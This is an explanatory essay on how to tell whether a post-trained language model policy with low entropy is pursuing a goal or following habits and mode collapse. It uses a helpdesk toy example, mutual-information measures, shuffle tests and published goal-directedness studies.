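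Existing results hint at both style and outcome selection. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the GRPO model's preferred opening was the same word in all 1,920 responses, which looks like a habit. The later choices seem to depend more on the problem, since fixed rules for inserting "Wait" couldn't replace them. But a good solver with no goals beyond its written answer would also be expected to adapt to the problem. And when accuracy depends on a choice between two near-synonyms, that may reflect a fragile writing process rather than a careful choice.

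A more telling experiment would change the situation so that the policy's usual tokens lower the score, for example by giving the model a calculator that returns wrong values or a problem where the standard method fails. If the policy switches to other tokens, and swapping those out lowers the score, it is adapting its method to get the result. If it keeps using its usual tokens, training probably gave it a method that works on problems like those it trained on. The experiment would also need to be run on tasks outside maths, because all these RLVR swap experiments used maths problems.

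## Whether a low-entropy policy counts as a strong optimizer

Suppose a computer helpdesk sees four faults equally often, and only one of four remedies, A, B, C or D, works for each fault. The reference model recommends a remedy at random. One trained policy always recommends A, and another always recommends the remedy that works.

For any given fault, each policy gives a single answer with probability 1, so both have zero entropy. Both also diverge from the reference model by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But the policy that always recommends A fixes 25% of the computers, the same as choosing at random, while the policy that matches the remedy to the fault fixes all of them. So if the stated score is the share of computers fixed, a policy that selects outcomes perfectly can have the same entropy and divergence as one that doesn't select them at all.

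One can still seriously argue that both policies are strong optimizers, because each is the best possible policy for some reward.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Under the standard training objective, the best policy is ref · exp(reward/β) / Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the DPO training method, solves this equation for the reward:

reward = β · ln(π/ref) + β · ln Z

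Z depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt and doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves β · ln(π/ref), the policy's implicit reward. Anyone can calculate this for any policy whose responses the reference model could also produce, and the policy is exactly optimal for it. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, this formula can represent every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt.

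With β at 1, the policy that always recommends A has an implicit reward of 1.39 for recommending A and minus infinity for anything else. It perfectly maximizes recommending A, just as a policy that starts every response with a stock phrase perfectly maximizes the use of that phrase. The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so a policy that diverges more always appears to achieve more.

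A maximum-entropy model of imperfect decision-making supports the same conclusion. It sets the probability of each action proportional to exp(k · U), where U is the action's expected utility and k measures how strictly the decision-maker follows its goal. When k is zero, every action is equally likely. As k grows, almost all the probability shifts to the best action. For a given utility, a higher k never raises the entropy and usually lowers it, so within this model, lower entropy means stronger pursuit of the goal.

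In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) built a formal measure on this model. They choose the k that best predicts a policy's actions, then calculate how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

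### The same measure with a stated score

This measure turns out to be a good reason not to count low entropy alone. For a single choice, it can be written as a difference between two divergences:

goal-directedness = KL(π ‖ random choice) − KL(π ‖ best-fitting model)

If the utility is fixing the computer, the policy that always finds the right remedy fits the model perfectly when k is infinite, so its goal-directedness is the full 1.39 nats. For the policy that always recommends A, changing k can only raise or lower the probability the model gives to the working remedy. Since A works exactly as often as a random choice would, the best fit is k = 0, and the policy's goal-directedness is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0.

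The argument from maximum-entropy models applies only once we have the right utility. If the utility rewards recommending A, the scores swap, and the policy that fixes every computer gets zero. MacDermott and colleagues point out that with a flexible enough set of utilities, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

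The implicit reward has the same weakness, because the policy itself defines it. It also can't show how strong the training pressure was. Doubling both the reward and the penalty coefficient β gives the same policy, so a divergence of 5 nats could come from a large reward with a strong penalty or a small reward with a weak one.

The measure reflects how well the utility predicts behaviour, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random. They also found that optimal policies in a small grid world scored lower as the target area grew and became easier to reach. A high success rate is weaker evidence of goal pursuit when most actions would have succeeded anyway.

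### When a goal explains more than a habit

A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy too. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) points out that there is no need to say the coin wants to land heads, since "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. By his test, attributing a goal is justified if it shortens the total description of what happens, including the words needed to describe the goal.

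On the helpdesk, "always recommends A" takes 2 bits to describe, because it picks one remedy from four. Listing the right remedy for each fault takes 2 bits per fault, so a list for four faults takes 8 bits. Suppose the description "recommends whatever works" takes 50 bits for an observer who already knows which remedies work. The list for four faults is much shorter than that description, but with 1,000 faults the list takes 2,000 bits and the description still takes 50.

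A perfect record on four faults isn't enough to show that a policy has a goal, because the policy may have memorized the four answers. It is worth attributing a goal to a policy when a short description, stated beforehand, predicts its answers to faults that nobody used to choose the description. An implicit reward fails this test because it is a list of the policy's log-ratios, which is no shorter than a description of the policy itself.

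Yudkowsky measures optimization by outcomes rather than actions. His measure is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that an undirected process would produce an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. A random remedy fixes the computer a quarter of the time, so each fix scores 2 bits. A failure scores zero because every possible outcome is at least as good.

The policy that always finds the right remedy scores 2 bits every time. The policy that always recommends A averages 0.5 bits, the same as the reference model, so that policy's 1.39 nats of divergence added nothing to the average outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later comparison of such measures, calls such a baseline a default distribution, meaning the outcomes we expect if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. The reference model's results are a natural default for judging what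 post-training added.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay raises a good statistical objection. If any real optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. Similarly, a helpdesk policy that fixes 40% of computers across thousands of faults isn't succeeding by luck, but a strong optimizer for repairs would presumably fix far more.

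### Reaching the target despite a disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of the essay's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

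A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizer. It still reaches the bottom after a push, but a barrier stops it. If a capable robot had the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, we would expect it to lift the ball over the barrier. When there is no barrier, the ball's final position is equally predictable with or without the robot. Flint counts the system with the robot as the stronger optimizer because it can cope with more kinds of disturbance.

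One can disturb a language model in a similar way by inserting a wrong step into a half-finished solution and letting the model continue. If it corrects the error and reaches the right answer, that is better evidence of outcome-directed selection than low entropy on undisturbed text is.

But a policy in mode collapse, which gives nearly the same output each time though many would do, can also recover from disturbance. For example, a policy that ends every response with "I hope this helps!", whatever text someone inserts, is reliably reaching a small target by Flint's definition. Robustness therefore also has to be judged against a stated score, or a verbal habit will count as strong optimization.

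### Mutual information between situation and action

The two helpdesk policies do differ in the mutual information between the fault and the recommendation, which doesn't depend on the score. Knowing the fault helps a lot in predicting what one policy will recommend, but doesn't help at all with the other.

Let S be the situation and A the action, and let π(a) be how often the policy takes action a across all situations. The mutual information is the average log-ratio between the policy's probability for an action in this situation and its overall probability for that action:

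I(A;S) = E[ ln π(a|s) − ln π(a) ]

The average of −ln π(a) is the entropy of the policy's actions over all situations, H(A). The average of −ln π(a|s) is the entropy that remains once we know the situation, H(A|S). So I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S), which rearranges to:

H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A|S)

The table applies this to five policies on the four-fault helpdesk.

| Policy | H(A) | I(A;S) | H(A given S) | Computers fixed |
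|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the reference model) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 25% |
| Always recommends A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Always right | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 100% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise random among the rest | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 70% |
| Always recommends the next fault's remedy | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0% |

Low H(A|S) therefore doesn't show whether a policy responds consistently to the situation or has collapsed to the same action everywhere. I(A;S) is high in the first case and low in the second.

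When the reference model ignores the situation, as this one does, the same algebra splits the divergence:

average KL(π ‖ ref) = I(A;S) + KL( π(A) ‖ ref(A) )

The last term compares how often the two models take each action overall. All 1.39 nats come from that term if the policy always recommends A, and from responding to the fault if the policy is always right. This exact split doesn't hold for a real base model, which does respond to its prompt, so it is better to measure each model's mutual information separately and compare the two.

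Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used this equation to study the reasoning that language models write when they act over several turns. They found that training could produce reasoning that varied a lot across repeated runs on the same input but hardly depended on what the input was. They call this template collapse. Measuring entropy alone doesn't detect it, because the wording still varies.

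Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the researchers estimated it from samples. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each prompt in a batch, then calculated how likely the model was to write each piece under every one of the prompts. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, its own prompt should usually give it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores them would match its own prompt only 1.56% of the time. They also compared each text's log-probability under its own prompt with the logarithm of its average probability over the batch. Added up over a whole text, this estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts, or 4.16 nats for 64, even if the true value is higher.

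The team mostly trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, on tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. In runs that deteriorated, mutual information fell before the success rate did.

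A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and part of it may come from a filter that Wang and colleagues varied. The filter kept only prompts on which the model's attempts had earned varied rewards, and stricter filtering raised both mutual information and success. With PPO, filtering increased peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. Wang and colleagues explain that when every attempt at a prompt earns the same reward, the reward gives no direction for learning, while the divergence penalty and the entropy bonus (an extra reward for varied output) act the same way on every prompt.

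### When one action is best everywhere

Suppose restarting the computer fixes all four faults. A policy that always recommends restarting then repairs every machine, and an excellent optimizer for repairs would make the same recommendations. Yet these recommendations have zero mutual information with the fault, just like those of a policy in mode collapse.

Here, the mutual information is zero because the situations were too similar, so it doesn't show that the policy lacks a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) deals with this problem by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Applying that definition to the helpdesk means adding cases where restarting does harm, such as a computer that would lose a day's unsaved work.

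Suppose half the test cases are now of this kind, and saving the work first is the right recommendation in all of them. The mutual information between the recommendation and the kind of case is 0.69 nats for a policy that switches whenever it should, and still zero for one that recommends restarting out of habit. This comparison works only if the prompt mentions the unsaved work or the policy can find out about it. Otherwise, even a policy that optimizes only for the outcome would have no reason to switch.

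Every action may also lead to the same result. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine replacing the mouse's cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. Pursuing the black hole then looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero when a system can't affect the utility, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer may depend on how one models the mouse's choices. This suggests testing a policy only where different actions lead to different scores.

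### Responding to irrelevant cues

The last policy in the table has as much mutual information as the perfect one, but it never fixes a computer. Its remedy depends on the fault but is always the wrong one. A policy that chose its remedy by the first letter of the user's name would fix 25% of computers, even though its actions would depend entirely on the prompt.

This problem is worse for text, because responses that begin by repeating the question are easy to match with their prompts. The estimated mutual information is then high even if the advice is always the same. It therefore makes sense to measure the dependence between the situation and the action that affects the score, such as the recommended remedy, rather than the full wording.

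A simple shuffle shows whether the dependence is useful. Keep the list of actions that the policy took, assign them to situations at random, and calculate the score again:

| Policy | Fixed | Fixed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 25% |
| Always recommends A | 25% | 25% |
| Chooses by the user's name | 25% | 25% |
| Always recommends the next fault's remedy | 0% | 25% |

The drop after shuffling is the part of the score that comes from matching actions to situations. It is at most the score's range times √(I(A;S)/2), where I(A;S) is the mutual information between actions and situations, so a policy with little mutual information can gain little from responding to its situation. High mutual information makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. If one remedy fixes everything, a policy that always recommends it scores 100% both before and after shuffling, and we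 can learn more only by changing the situation.

Real models respond to both relevant and irrelevant features. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving right.

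The researchers then put a key in a grid with no door to unlock. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route went towards it. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Keys are worth collecting in many games, so the model may have carried over a strategy that usually works. These results fit a policy that selects for reaching the goal but has a few habits it follows whether or not they help.

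### A guarantee based on closeness

Some readers may think the cause of the divergence doesn't matter. If a safety argument assumes the policy stays close to the reference model, a large divergence undermines it whether the cause was style, mode collapse or a goal.

*Direct Preference Optimization* gives the usual reasons for keeping a policy close to its reference model. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty on divergence preserves variety. A purely stylistic change can take the policy outside the range where the reward model is reliable. Low entropy makes a mistake worse, since a policy that gives only one response will repeat any error that the reward model failed to catch.

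Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million attempts. If the policy's divergence is 0.1 nats, its rate of harmful responses can be no higher than about 1.2%. At 9.2 nats, the divergence of the policy with the stock opening, the limit rises to 71%. This limit is the same whatever caused the divergence.

This reply is correct about the guarantee, but losing the guarantee isn't evidence of harm. If the base model's continuations after the stock opening are no more harmful than its other responses, the policy's true rate is still one in a million. Since we know the divergence comes from the opening, we could also restore some protection by starting the base model's responses with the same phrase and measuring how often they are harmful. This test would miss the problem if the divergence came from selecting for a result.

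Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on divergence from the reference model mostly kept the policy near that model without making its reasoning depend more on the input.

### How to judge a low-entropy policy

1. Name the score, and write down in advance which changes to the situation should change the action.
2. Check separately that the policy knows enough to succeed, for example by asking it which remedy fixes each fault.
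3. Vary the situation. Include new cases that call for different actions, and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's name.
4. Run each case many times and record the action taken and the score.
5. Calculate H(A|S), I(A;S) and the drop in score after shuffling.
6. Block the usual action or make it fail, and make sure the policy can learn that this has happened.
7. See whether the policy still reaches the outcome by another route.
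8. Repeat the test on the reference model to find out what post-training added.

In step 4, the probability of the final action token can be misleading. Arghal and colleagues note that this probability approaches 1 once a model has written out its reasoning, so they counted actions across repeated runs instead. If a model's reasoning leads to action A in half the runs and action B in the other half, the final token's probability may be close to 1 in every run, even though the choice between A and B has 0.69 nats of entropy.

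Small samples also make mutual information look too high. With four situations and four actions, the estimate for a policy that chooses at random will be about 0.11 nats after 40 runs in total, and about 0.01 after 400. Shuffling the actions among the runs many times, and recomputing the estimate each time, shows how large it can be by chance.

Step 6 has to block the action and not just the words for it. If someone stops the policy from writing "restart", it may write "turn it off and on again", which shows only that it can rephrase. Telling it that the power button is broken is a better test. The possible results look like this:

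| Change to the test | Policy that restarts out of habit | Policy that follows an irrelevant cue | Policy that selects for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that needs another remedy | Still recommends restarting | Changes only if the cue changes | Changes remedy |
| A different user name | No change | May change remedy | No change |
| A broken power button | Still recommends restarting | Changes only if the cue changes | Finds another way |

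Arghal and colleagues ran a test like this, with a locked door across the route to the goal. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that it can take an indirect route to a result, but weaker evidence that it would work out a new route by itself, because the prompt had explained what the key and door were for.

A policy that passes may still be pursuing a slightly different goal from the one in the score. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A helpdesk policy might select for working computers or for users who stop complaining, and these goals lead to different choices only when a user would be satisfied with a bad repair. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property, and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system.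 This is partly true of the procedure, since its verdict always depends on the chosen score and situations, but once people agree on those, whether the computers get fixed is a matter of fact.

A policy that fails when its usual action is blocked may have no goal, or it may lack the information needed to reach its goal another way. Adding a working alternative to the prompt helps distinguish these explanations. If the policy then takes the alternative, it probably lacked the information. But if it still recommends restarting a device when the prompt describes both the broken power button and the alternative, it is almost certainly following a habit.
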